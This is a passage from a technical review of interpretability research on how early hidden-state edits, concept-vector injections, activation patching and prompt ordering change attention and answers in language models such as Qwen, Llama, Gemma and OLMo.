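In every case, the change from the earlier edit was slightly larger than the direct edit by the time it reached the same layer, and it pointed in a different direction. The angles between the two changes were about 36 and 49 degrees in GPT-OSS, and 80 degrees in Qwen2.5 after only one layer. These comparisons used edits of about 2.5 percent, half the size used for the layer-2 measurement.

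In GPT-OSS, editing after layer 10 strongly affected attention to the first token, editing after layer 9 had a small effect, and editing after layer 8 had almost none. Neither the size of the change nor the retained change in singular values predicted this decline.

The lengths and angles suggest that the part of each change along the direct change had its effect on attention mostly cancelled by the rest. A change of 3.0 percent with a cosine of 0.81 has a component of about 2.4 percent along the direct change, nearly as large as the direct change itself. For the edit after layer 8, the component is about 2.3 percent. If a first-order approximation holds, these components alone should have had nearly the full effect on attention. This calculation is approximate because the cosines leave out any shift in the average state, which could itself have affected attention.

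Part of the turn may also come from how the edit is constructed. The earlier edit uses the directions $v_k$ of its own layer's hidden states, which differ from those at the later layer, so the two changes would differ somewhat even if the layer between them left its input unchanged. Comparing the same change immediately before and after a layer would separate the two causes.

Other evidence suggests that directions change with depth. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) measured the direction associated with a concept separately at each layer in four models. Directions two layers apart usually had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, and those eight layers apart were almost as different as random ones. An edit aimed at a later head may therefore need a different direction at each layer. This matters more if few directions stay appreciably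 strong through many layers.

### Where the method reaches its limits

Yang and Song couldn't construct a suitable pattern for every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sink was already present at the first measured layer, and in Gemma 3 12B it appeared very early. New sets of prompts for GLM-4 and Qwen3 lacked the groups needed to calculate $d$. Longer prompts can also remove the variation in where the sink forms. At 256 tokens, 499 of 500 prompts for Qwen3 formed a sink at the same layer. In Qwen3.6-27B, sinks repeatedly appeared and disappeared, so there was no single layer at which they formed. The effect therefore remains untested in many current models, though these cases are not evidence against it.

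The first token is also an unusual target because its key is nearly constant in later layers and many heads attend to it by default. A head's attention to a name or an instruction may be easier or harder to change than its attention to the first token.

The edited states may not occur in ordinary text. The average state and the directions $v_k$ depend on the whole prompt, so the edit changes the states of early tokens according to what comes after them. In a normal run, the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier ones. The random controls have the same problem, so comparing them with $d$ doesn't solve it.

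An instruction placed after the first token can't change that token's hidden state at any layer. It can affect attention to the first token only by changing the queries of later tokens or the keys that compete with the first token's key. The singular-value edit changes both, as well as the first token's own key. Repeating the edit while restoring the first token's original hidden state would show how much of the effect an instruction could produce.

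## A concept vector added at one token

Yang and Song changed the state of every token in a prompt by a few percent. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, made a much larger change to the state of one token and found attention heads that respond to it 17 to 29 layers later.

The method comes from research on whether language models can report on their own hidden states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added vectors for concepts, such as text in capital letters, to the hidden states of Claude models and asked them whether they noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. Zou and colleagues had models choose from a short list of answers instead of responding to an open question, which makes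 it easier to trace how the injection affects the answer.

### The task

The prompt lists ten labeled words, such as "TOKEN 5: suppress", and states that a researcher may have added a concept vector at one of them. The model must answer with that word's label or "none". In an injected run, the researchers add the vector to the hidden state at one of the ten words. A clean run uses the same text with no vector added. The researchers score only the first output position, so the model can't use its own earlier output to detect the injection.

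To make a vector for a concept, they run the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept and take the last token's state at the injection layer. They subtract the average of such states over English vocabulary words and scale the result to length 1. If $v$ is this vector and $h$ the state at the chosen word, the injected state is

$$h' = h + \alpha\, \lVert h \rVert\, v,$$

where $\alpha$ is the relative size of the perturbation.

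| Model | Layers | Vector added after layer | Relative size | Correct position, injected runs | Correct "none", clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 3 | 3 | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0 | 6 | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 0 | 5 | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would give 10 percent. The percentages are averages over six kinds of labels: digits, letters and number words, each in order or shuffled. Results differ greatly between these kinds, especially in Llama, which output a position on 26 of the 30 clean prompts with shuffled digits.

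These accuracies come from favourable conditions. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and size that gave the highest accuracy in each model, then kept the 300 concepts that worked best. They did, however, test on new words. They also drew a comparison group from the 300 weakest of 3,000 shortlisted concepts. With digits in order, accuracy for that group was 2 percent in Qwen, 21 percent in Llama and 18 percent in Gemma.

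### Early, but not small

Layer numbers start from zero, so the vector enters after the first layer in Llama and Gemma, and after the fourth in Qwen. The search covered every layer, and these early layers gave the highest accuracy. *Detecting the Disturbance* reports a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B on a ten-sentence version of the task. The model picked the injected sentence up to 88 percent of the time after injection at layer 2, but did no better than chance after injection at layer 11 or above.

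The added vector is large, at three to six times the length of the state it joins, while Yang and Song's largest edit was a tenth as long as the state. If the vector is perpendicular to the state, adding it turns the state by 72 degrees in Qwen, 81 in Llama and 79 in Gemma. GPT-2 small's output began to respond to random rotations at about 40 degrees. The change is limited only in that it affects one token. Zou and colleagues tried no relative size below 1, so their results don't show whether a change of a few percent would have any of the effects below.

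### Attention just after the injection

*Detecting the Disturbance* directly measures how an early injection changes attention in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers added a concept vector to every token of one of five sentences after layer 2, then compared the last token's attention to each sentence with its attention in a run without the injection. In every trial, the injected sentence gained the most attention in all 32 heads of layer 3.

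This is less surprising than it sounds, because only the injected tokens' keys have changed in layer 3, so the weights on all the other tokens must rise or fall together. A head can therefore point to the right sentence only by giving it more attention, or to a wrong one only by giving the right one less. The result does show that every head gave the right sentence more attention.

The test is more informative in higher layers, where the changes have had time to spread. In layers 4 to 8, the largest increase fell on the injected sentence in 67 to 97 percent of cases. In layers 20 to 31, the average was 37 percent, compared with 20 percent by chance. An early change can therefore affect attention weights about twenty layers later. However, the test counts even a tiny increase, and the injected vector was large, about 2.4 times as long as a typical state at that layer. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues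 (2026) measured the typical state length there as 2.46 in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*.

### Router heads

Zou and colleagues looked for the heads that determine which position the model names. They sorted the last token's hidden states into ten clusters at each layer and checked how well the clusters matched the injected positions. The match improved abruptly at layer 24 in Qwen, 17 in Llama and 29 in Gemma. They then replaced each head's output at the last token, one head at a time, with its output from the clean run. Most replacements hardly affected accuracy. The largest drops came from replacing one or two heads in the layer where the match had improved, and the researchers call these router heads.

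In an injected run, the router heads' attention from the last token increases on the token just after the injected word, usually the "TOKEN" that begins the next item, and not on the injected word itself. An earlier head probably copies information about the injection one token forward, much as a previous-token head changes the key that an induction head later matches. Zou and colleagues don't identify such a head, and the last token's query may also have changed. Their attention maps show the increase for individual prompts, but they don't report its average size.

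To test whether this attention affects the answer, they left the vector at one word but forced the router heads to put all of the last token's attention on the token after a different word.

| Model | Names the redirected position | Names the injected position | Names another position | Answers "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63% | 2% | 2% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 4% | 8% | 18% |
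| Gemma 3 12B | 36% | 28% | 6% | 31% |

Qwen and Llama usually answered with the position the attention had been redirected to, even though nothing had been injected there. The effect was weaker in Gemma, where the injected position remained the most common answer when the digits were in order. The experiment is good evidence that changing the attention weights of one or two heads can change the output. It doesn't show how much of an injection's ordinary effect depends on those heads' attention, because an injection alone wouldn't normally move all of a head's attention to one token.

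### Gate heads

A second group of heads, in the middle layers just below the router heads, mostly determines whether the model's output names any position. Zou and colleagues trained a selection procedure to find one set of 32 heads whose outputs could switch position reports on and one set of 32 that could switch them off. The two sets share about half of their heads. The researchers call both kinds gate heads.

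| Model | "None" in injected runs | "None" after restoring clean gate outputs | Position named in clean runs | Position named after inserting injected gate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38% | 82% | 11% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 61% | 37% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24% | 81% | 12% | 63% |

Random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had weaker effects. When the gate outputs came from a clean run and the router outputs from an injected one, the models still answered "none" in 54 to 76 percent of cases, so the router heads couldn't make up for the clean gate heads.

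The researchers also combined gate head outputs from an injection at one position with router head outputs from an injection at another. The models reported the position used for the router outputs in 38 to 40 percent of runs and the position used for the gate outputs in 3 to 5 percent. The gate heads therefore mainly affect whether the model reports a position, and the router heads mainly affect which position it reports, though each group has some influence on both.

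*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had already found a two-stage mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, but attention played little part in it. After an injection at layer 37 of 62, features in the next few layers responded to the vector and suppressed later features that favour the answer "No". No single attention head seemed to matter. Cancelling the response of the feed-forward block in layer 45 lowered the detection rate from 39 to 24 percent.

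The difference may come from where the vector is added. In the ten-word task, the information has to get from one word to the last token, and only attention can carry it there. Lindsey's protocol, on which the Gemma experiment builds, also adds the vector at the tokens that produce the answer, where feed-forward blocks can respond to it directly.

### Changed keys and changed queries

Patching a gate head's output doesn't show whether its attention weights or its values changed, so Zou and colleagues also measured the weights. For concepts with high accuracy, the injection changed the last token's attention weights in the gate heads by a vector with an average Euclidean length of 0.085 in Qwen, 0.049 in Llama and 0.162 in Gemma. Because the changes in a set of attention weights sum to zero, their total variation is at least this length divided by $\sqrt2$. An average of at least 6, 3 and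 11 percent of the attention in these heads therefore moved between tokens.

To find out why, the researchers split each score change into two terms. With $q'$ for the last token's query in the injected run,

$$\Delta s_j = \underbrace{\frac{q' \cdot \Delta k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}}_{\text{key term}} + \underbrace{\frac{\Delta q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}}_{\text{query term}}.$$

This is the three-term formula for a score change, with the product of the two changes included in the key term. For example, if the query goes from 2 to 2.5 and the key from 1 to 3, the unscaled score rises by 5.5. The key term contributes 2.5 × 2 = 5, and the query term contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The key term's 5 includes the product of the two changes, 0.5 × 2 = 1.

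They then subtracted one term at a time from the last token's scores in the gate heads and ran the rest of the model. The table shows how much each removal changed the attention pattern, measured by KL divergence, and how it affected accuracy for the high-accuracy concepts with digits in order.

| Model | Attention change without query term | Attention change without key term | Accuracy, both terms | Accuracy without query term | Accuracy without key term |
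|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.035 | 0.158 | 48.3% | 43.6% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.013 | 0.041 | 69.3% | 67.3% | 65.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.121 | 0.398 | 83.7% | 83.1% | 58.2% |

The key term matters more in all three models. Removing it lowers accuracy by 16 percentage points in Qwen and 25 in Gemma, but only 4 in Llama. This edit affects the gate heads only through their attention scores, so the drop in accuracy links the early injection to the output through changed attention weights.

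The two terms had similar overall sizes, but the query term had less effect because it spread small changes over much of the prompt, and softmax cancels any part of a shift that all the scores share. The key term concentrated its effect on fewer tokens.

### Changed weights and changed values

A second split makes attention weights look less important. Zou and colleagues divided the change in each gate head's output into re-routing (changed attention weights) and mixing (changed values), and counted the cross term as mixing. Subtracting the re-routing part lowered accuracy from 48 to 39 percent in Qwen, from 69 to 68 percent in Llama and from 84 to 74 percent in Gemma. Subtracting the mixing part lowered it to 4, 54 and 14 percent, respectively.

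But the cross term can be large after such a big injection. Suppose the injection raises a token's attention weight from 0.02 to 0.20 and its value from 0 to 10. The head's output rises by 2, and all of that increase counts as mixing in the split because the old value was 0. The changed value would have added only 0.2 at the old weight, so the other 1.8 is the cross term.

The large drop after removing the mixing part therefore doesn't show that the values alone caused most of the effect. Subtracting the key term from the scores tests the weights better, because it also reduces how much of a changed value reaches the last token. Even with the key term subtracted, the gate heads passed on a good deal of information, particularly in Llama.

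### Why some concepts move attention more

Some concept vectors changed the gate heads' attention much more than others at the same layer and relative size. Zou and colleagues applied a singular value decomposition to the changes in the keys of the ten tokens that follow the listed words. The leading component accounted for 65 to 81 percent of the squared size of the score response. Its contribution depends on the size of the key change and on how well that change lines up with the last token's query.

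High-accuracy and low-accuracy concepts differed more in how well the query aligned with the leading key change than in the size of that change. The leading key change was 8 to 22 percent larger for high-accuracy concepts, while the query's component along it was 20 to 80 percent larger. The queries were about equally long in both groups. The key changes for high-accuracy concepts also raised the score at the correct token more consistently.

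| Model | Average score increase from the key term, high-accuracy concepts | Same, low-accuracy concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.70 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.14 | 0.91 |

If nothing else changed, a score increase of 1.70 would raise an attention weight of 1 percent to about 5 percent, while an increase of 0.32 would raise it to only 1.4 percent. This agrees with the results for induction heads, where small edits had large effects if they lay in a direction that a later head reads. The evidence here comes from comparing groups of concepts, because the experiment didn't change the alignment itself.

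In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector three times as long as the state moves the normalized state about 23 times as far as adding one 5 percent as long. If the attention score changed in proportion, the smaller edit would raise it by about 0.07, and an attention weight of 1 percent would become 1.07 percent. This estimate is rough because plateaus and saturated heads could make the true effect smaller or larger, and nobody has run this test on these heads.

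### Random vectors of the same length

Zou and colleagues repeated the task with random vectors at the same layers and relative sizes. With digits in order, accuracy fell from 48 to 0.8 percent in Qwen, from 72 to 6.7 percent in Llama and from 84 to 0 percent in Gemma. The scores fell below 10 percent because the models mostly answered "none". They named a position no more often than in clean runs, so a large disturbance alone isn't enough to trigger a report.

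It may still be enough to leave some information about where the vector was added. When Qwen and Llama did name a position after a random injection, they were right about a quarter of the time, while guessing would be right a tenth of the time. Rubin and colleagues ran a version with nine sentences and no "none" option on OLMo 3 32B before it had any training as an assistant. After layer 6, they added vectors four times as long as a typical state. The model found the right sentence in 33 percent of runs with random vectors and 43 percent with concept vectors, where guessing would give 11 percent. A simple classifier applied to the last token's state in layer 24 reached 80 and 86 percent, respectively.

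A model's answer can miss changes that are present in its hidden states. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model usually denied that anyone had injected a concept into its earlier context, although its middle layers carried clear signs of the injection. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 percent.

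The random control shows that direction matters for the report, but Zou and colleagues give no attention weights for random vectors, so we can't tell whether direction also matters for attention. A random injection might change the router heads' attention without getting past the gate heads.

A trace of the injection in later hidden states also does not imply that attention weights changed. Even in networks with random weights, Rubin and colleagues could recover the location of a strong injection from hidden states 256 tokens after the end of the list. Blocking attention from later tokens to the injected sentence removed the trace completely, so attention carried it, but perhaps only through changed value vectors.

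### What the reports can establish

The first of two objections to the claim that models notice injections is that an injection may simply bias them towards saying "yes". In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Llama 3.1 8B seemed to detect injections at layer 0 with up to 97 percent accuracy, but the same injections made it almost exactly as likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Asking the model which of ten positions received the injection avoids this problem, because a general bias towards reporting something wouldn't favour the correct position. After a concept injection, Qwen and Gemma were right almost 90 percent of the time when they named a position.

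Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a harder objection. If an experiment has only injected and clean runs, a model can succeed by detecting that something is unusual, without distinguishing a change to its hidden states from anything else unusual. They added runs without an injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often classified these as injections. The models still failed to tell the two apart when manipulation through the text was offered as a separate answer.

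Zou and colleagues reply that a general anomaly detector should also respond to random vectors. They also replaced a listed word with the concept word itself, without an injection, and the models picked out its position in at most 11 percent of runs. These controls make it unlikely that the models react to any large disturbance or any odd word. They don't rule out a detector that responds to unusual states in certain directions, and the study has no equivalent of the misleading prompt. The researchers count anomaly detection as introspection if the model's report depends on the internal change and isn't a direct translation of it, so they don't see it as a rival explanation.

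Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often detect an injection without naming the concept. This is compatible with the failure of random vectors, because a mechanism can respond only to certain directions without identifying what they represent. The attention results hold whether or not the model understands what happened to it, because they concern how an early change reaches the answer.

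## Replacing an instruction's hidden states layer by layer

Zou and colleagues added vectors several times as long as the hidden states themselves, so the resulting states may have been unlike any that ordinary text produces. Copying a state from a second run of the same model, on a prompt with a different instruction, avoids this problem. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) did this one layer at a time in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* to find out how far up the network an instruction word still affects the answer.

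### Swapping one word

One of their prompts lists two fields, "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", and tells the model to return the value of the requested field. Near its end, the prompt names "glyph" as that field, so the correct answer is "sigma". A second prompt is identical except that it names "fruit", so the correct answer is "orange".

The experiment uses activation patching. It runs the model on the "glyph" prompt but, at one layer, replaces the hidden state at "glyph" with the state at "fruit" from the other prompt's run. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model then gives the other prompt's answer.

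With a patch at layer 10, the tokens after the field name attend to the hidden states of "glyph" below that layer and those of "fruit" above it. If the answer switches, the later tokens were still getting the deciding information from the field name. If it doesn't, the information they had already received from the lower layers was enough to determine the answer.

Two other tasks work the same way. In one, Jack wants to go to the park and Ben to the river, and the swapped word determines which of them the question is about. In the other, the model returns the first or last letter of a word such as "moonlight".

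### The onset

Pola and Balasubramanian tested versions of Llama with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which have 16, 28 and 32 layers respectively. In all three models and all three tasks, the flip rate was high from the earliest layers up to some depth, then dropped and stayed near zero. They call the last layer before the drop the onset of instruction following. The depth of this layer varied between tasks and models, and the paper marks it on the plots but doesn't list the layer numbers.

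To locate the onset, they fit a step to each curve. They try every division of the layers into a lower and an upper group of at least two layers each, and choose the one whose group averages fit the curve best. For flip rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0 in layers 0 to 5, the best division comes after layer 2, with averages of 0.87 and 0.07. But this method finds an onset in any curve. It also divides a steady decline of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 after layer 2, so the evidence for a real boundary is the curve's shape rather than the fit.

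The architecture largely determines both ends of the curve. Replacing the word's embedding before the first layer would turn one prompt into the other, so the flip rate there would equal the model's accuracy on the second prompt. Replacing the word's state after the last layer can't change the answer, because no attention layer follows. The experiment shows where the flip rate falls between these ends and how steeply.

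The steepness is hard to interpret because each answer either flips or doesn't. Suppose a patch at layer 5 puts "orange" 4 points ahead of "sigma", and the lead shrinks by 1 point for each layer later the patch is applied. Patches up to layer 8 then flip the answer, and patches from layer 10 on don't. If all the prompts behave alike, the flip rate falls from 100 percent to zero between layers 8 and 10, even though the word's influence declines steadily. Plotting the difference between the two answers' scores at each layer would show whether the handover is as abrupt as it looks.

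The onset was at about the same depth in tasks with two steps. One of these prompts lists "color: indigo" and "animal: camel" and asks for the first letter of the selected field's value, so swapping "color" for "animal" changes the answer from "i" to "c". The extra step didn't make the later tokens depend on the field name through more layers. This is plausible because the name still selects a field, and the second step uses only that field's value.

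### A control that could not fail

As a control, the researchers replaced the states of an equal number of tokens in the part of the prompt that both versions share. The flip rate was zero at every layer. They take this as evidence that the flips come from the instruction and not from disturbing the model in general.

However, in all the example prompts, the shared tokens come before the instruction. Because of the causal mask, their states can't depend on the instruction, so they are identical in the two runs at every layer. The control therefore replaces each state with an exact copy of itself, which can't change anything. This confirms that the code works, but it doesn't test for general sensitivity.

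Adding a random vector of the same length at the field name would test this better. So would using the state of an unrelated word such as "river", which should make the model fail without making it answer "orange". The main result holds without these controls, because a general disturbance would not be expected to produce the other prompt's answer so reliably.

### Where the information goes

Pola and Balasubramanian also replaced the state of the prompt's last token, from which the model predicts the answer. They report these results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

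| Replaced tokens | Flip rate before the onset | Flip rate after the onset |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction word | High | Near zero |
| Shared tokens (control) | Zero | Zero |
| The last token | Near zero | Rises after a delay, to a lower peak |

Changing the instruction word's hidden state affects the answer in early layers but not past the onset. By then, the later tokens carry enough of the original instruction to determine the answer. Csordás and colleagues similarly found that erasing a single token's state mattered only in about the first half of the layers.

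The delay suggests that the information doesn't go straight to the last token. Just above the onset, replacing either the instruction word or the last token rarely flips the answer, so the instruction must be present at the tokens between them, such as those that ask for a one-word answer, or spread over several tokens so that replacing any one isn't enough to flip it.

Pola and Balasubramanian conclude that layers above the onset don't read the instruction word again, but the flip rate doesn't show this. If the later tokens already favour "sigma" by 3 points, and reading the replaced word again adds 1 point for "orange", the answer stays "sigma" even though the later layers read the word. Heads above the onset could even give the word most of their attention without changing the answer.

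### A request or an answer

One result is ambiguous because both prompts contain the same two fields. The word "fruit" comes after the list, so the model can look up "orange" at that token. A state copied from a middle layer may therefore carry either the request for the fruit field or the answer itself.

Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, used prompts that differ in both content and question to test what the last token's state carries. For example, the first prompt tells a story and asks for its city, while the second tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for something else, such as the main character's name. They copied the last token's state from the first run into the second. The model should then name the first story's city if the state carries an answer, or "Paris" if it carries only the request.

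In Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers, the result depended on the layer:

| Layer of the patch | Typical answer | Likely content of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Below 13 | The second prompt's own answer | Neither request nor answer |
| 15 to 16 | The first request applied to the second story | The request |
| Above 27 | The first prompt's own answer | The answer |

When the request was transplanted at layer 15 or 16, the model carried it out as accurately as it normally answers questions, but at layer 14 the transplant had no such effect. Variengien and Winsor suspect that the model works out the request over several layers at the question's own tokens and attention then carries it to the last token.

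The experiments covered 18 models with up to 70 billion parameters and 15 sets of retrieval tasks, counting only the combinations of model and task set that the model could normally solve. In 98 of 106 combinations, a patch at the best layer gave the transplanted request's answer at least 70 percent of its usual probability. In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, the best layers were 39 to 43 for every task. The transplant also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the state seems to represent the question's meaning rather than its place in the prompt.

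Variengien and Winsor's results also differ from Pola and Balasubramanian's in the late layers. The last token's final state alone determines the next token, so replacing that token's state near the top of the network should switch nearly every answer. Variengien and Winsor found roughly this. In Pola and Balasubramanian's experiments on Llama, however, replacing the last token's state flipped fewer answers than replacing the instruction word's state. They attribute the lower peak to a weaker, more compressed signal at the last token, but that can't explain a weak effect in the topmost layers.

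### What a flipped answer implies about attention

Neither study measured how the patches changed attention weights, but the designs limit how a patch can change the answer. In the task with two fields, the tokens for "sigma" and "orange" have the same keys and values whichever field the instruction names. A later token can therefore get different information from them only if its attention weights change, and this change must come from its query.

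This leaves two explanations for a flipped answer. The changed instruction may shift a head's attention from "sigma" to "orange", or heads may deliver both words in the same proportions as before and a feed-forward block may then select one. The same two explanations apply to the transplanted request, because the patch changes only the last token and "Paris" has to come from the unaltered story.

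Redirected attention seems the more likely explanation for retrieval. Variengien and Winsor examined Pythia-2.8B more closely and found late heads that attend to the city's name when the question asks for the city. Some of them do so only for particular cities, such as Cusco, so even a small change in the content can alter which heads take part. But if the instructions ask for the first or last letter of "moonlight", a head could attend to the same word in both cases, and the feed-forward blocks could then select the letter.

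In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to trace the choice of an answer symbol in multiple-choice questions to the attention in a single middle layer. This doesn't show whether the attention weights or the values changed.

Freezing the later attention weights on "sigma" and "orange" at their original levels would show whether the early change in Pola and Balasubramanian's prompts works by redirecting attention. If the patched word then no longer flipped the answer, redirected attention would have caused the flip.

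### A meaningful change, but not a small one

Swapping an instruction word changes its hidden state a great deal. If two words have embeddings of equal length at right angles, replacing one with the other is a change of relative size 1.41. By comparison, Yang and Song's main edit after layer 1 had a relative size of 0.05. Pola and Balasubramanian don't report the sizes of their changes. These sizes probably vary with depth, so part of the decline in the flip rate could reflect a smaller difference between the two runs.

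Moving the word's state only part of the way from "glyph" to "fruit" would connect these results with the experiments on small changes. At 5 percent of the distance, the answer would probably stay the same, since such small moves hardly change many models' outputs. The attention weights on "sigma" and "orange" might still shift measurably. Nobody has run this test on these prompts.

The prompts are also short and artificial. Each contains everything the model needs, the answers are single tokens, and the model doesn't reason in writing before it answers. The instruction word comes near the end, so only the few tokens after it can attend to it. An instruction at the start of a prompt can alter the states of all the content that follows, including the keys that later heads match, so its influence might last longer or take other routes.

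### Instruction vectors at the final full stop

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo-2 models prompts that begin with an instruction, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym.", followed by the adjective. They copied the hidden state at the instruction's full stop onto a filler token in front of the adjective, in a run without the instruction. This moved the correct answer up in the model's ranking, so the full stop's state carries at least part of the instruction. They call these states instruction vectors.

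Copying the states from two layers sometimes worked much better than copying either alone. When the 1-billion-parameter base model had to state whether an animal can fly, copying the states from layers 4 and 8 raised the correct answer's average reciprocal rank by 0.17, while neither layer alone raised it by more than about 0.05. (Reciprocal rank is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and so on.) Copying the state from a single layer can therefore understate the instruction's effect. The advantage of combining layers varied, although Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe it as a general property. In a fine-tuned version of the same model, copying the state from layer 3 alone did as well on antonyms as copying the states from the best pair of layers.

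They then looked for the routes that information takes from the full stop to the answer, without changing any states:

1. Run the whole prompt and record the attention weights.
2. For each head and token, keep only the link to the token that receives the most attention.
3. Join these links across layers into paths from the full stop to the output, treating the feed-forward blocks and normalization as fixed linear maps.
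4. Keep a path if its contribution alone would put the correct answer among the top 100 tokens.

A head counts as active for a prompt if it lies on one of the remaining paths. The table compares the heads active for antonyms with those active for comparatives (such as "bigger"). An overlap of 1 means the same heads were active for both, and 0 means they had none in common.

| Version of OLMo-2 1B | Layers 0–2 | Layers 6–9 | Layers 10–15 |
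|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| After further preference training | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

In the two fine-tuned models, nearly the same heads were active in the earliest layers, and the sets differed most in layers 6 to 9. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the early layers build the instruction vector in much the same way for every task, and that the vector then determines which heads carry out the task. The contrast between layers is weaker when the tracing follows the two most-attended tokens instead of one. In the base model, this change raises the overlap in layers 6 to 9 from 0.50 to 0.93.

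The early overlap comes partly from the prompts. In layer 0, the full stop and the adjective have the same embeddings under both instructions, so their queries, keys and values are the same too. The heads can respond differently to the instruction only after attention has carried information to these tokens from the instruction's other words.

The difference in later layers is also weaker evidence for redirected attention than it seems. The two tasks have different correct answers, and step 4 keeps only paths that favour the correct one, so a head with the same attention weights in both runs could count as active for "bigger" and inactive for "small". Because only the largest weight is kept, the path also changes if a head's weights on two tokens go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, although almost no attention has moved. A much larger change, from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.55 and 0.45, leaves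 the path the same.

The tracing is also correlational. One could test whether instruction vectors select heads by copying the antonym vector into a run with the comparative instruction and measuring the total variation distance between each later head's attention with and without the copied vector.

The task about flying helps to explain where an instruction's influence comes from. Its instruction has two sentences, the second of which tells the model to answer "yes" or "no". The largest number of strong paths started at the full stop after the first sentence. The model apparently summarizes an instruction as soon as a sentence completes it, before it reaches the question.

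### Identity cues in earlier messages

A prompt can also affect an answer without giving any instruction. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied conversations in which a user mentions a Kwanzaa celebration or uses teenage slang, then asks for five movie recommendations. They compared each conversation with a neutral one on the same topics, using five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

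The two versions of a conversation can differ in length, so the researchers patched only the last token. They copied its state, just after one layer's attention, from the run with cues into the neutral run. Instead of counting changed answers, they measured how much closer the next-token probabilities moved to those of the run with cues:

$$\text{effect} \approx 1 - \frac{\text{JSD}(p_{\text{patched}},\, p_{\text{cued}})}{\text{JSD}(p_{\text{neutral}},\, p_{\text{cued}})}.$$

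If the divergence falls from 0.20 to 0.05, the patch has closed 75 percent of the gap. Unlike a flip rate, this measure registers shifts too small to change the most likely token. The researchers left out the 40 percent of conversations with the smallest gaps because there was too little difference to recover.

They ranked the layers by this effect, but a high rank doesn't show that the model picks up the cues in that layer. The effect must be complete in the last layer, since only the last token's own feed-forward block remains before the prediction. A late layer can rank high just because the information arrived in a much earlier layer. The lowest layer at which the patch works would be more informative.

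In the ten highest-ranked layers, the size of the hidden-state difference often predicted how much the recommendations changed. The highest correlation was 0.87, for cues associated with Asian users in Llama 3 8B. For cues associated with white users, which had no significant effect on any model's recommendations, the correlations were at most 0.34. In the three models where the researchers measured this, combining two kinds of cues changed the recommendations 28 to 38 percent less than the sum of their separate effects.

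The cues appear several messages before the last token, so attention must have carried their influence to that token, but the study doesn't measure attention weights. The cues also introduce their own topics, so a model might recommend different movies after a mention of Kwanzaa because of the holiday itself, without representing anything about the user's identity.

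## Adding or moving text at the start of the prompt

Users can change a language model's prompt but not its hidden states, so experiments with real text are the closest test of what an early instruction does. These experiments are harder to interpret than patching, because moving or adding text changes positions, length and meaning at the same time.

### Options before or after the passage

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, moved text without adding any. They used reading tests that consist of a passage, a question and four answer options, and put the passage either first or last in the prompt. They tested 21 open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 families, on four datasets. Average accuracy was 69.3 percent with the passage first and 54.5 percent with it last. The gap averaged 14.7 points and was larger for longer passages.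 It was 21 to 25 points in the two datasets with passages of about 200 to 300 tokens, and 6 to 7 points in the two with passages of about 70 tokens.

The causal mask explains the difference. When the options come first, they can't attend to the passage, so their hidden states don't depend on it. The last token can attend to both, but the model has to compare the passage with options it processed without that context. Deleting the passage hardly changed the models' accuracy in this order, so they made little use of it.

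Two other explanations fit the results less well. Five worked examples of the order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points, too little if the order were merely unfamiliar. The models also hadn't lost the options, since they could repeat them correctly 95 percent of the time when the passage came last and 94 percent when it came first.

Models that don't process text strictly from left to right had much smaller gaps. The gap was 2.3 points in Flan-T5, whose encoder lets all the prompt's tokens attend to one another, and close to zero in Dream, a text diffusion model. But it was 18.5 points in FalconMamba-7B, which processes text from left to right and has no attention layers. A large order effect can therefore occur without any change in attention weights, as long as the model processes some of the text without access to the rest.

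Ok and Lee then changed what the options could read:

| Prompt | Average accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.3% | |
| Passage first, options blocked from attending to it | 42.5% | −26.8 points |
| Options first | 54.5% | |
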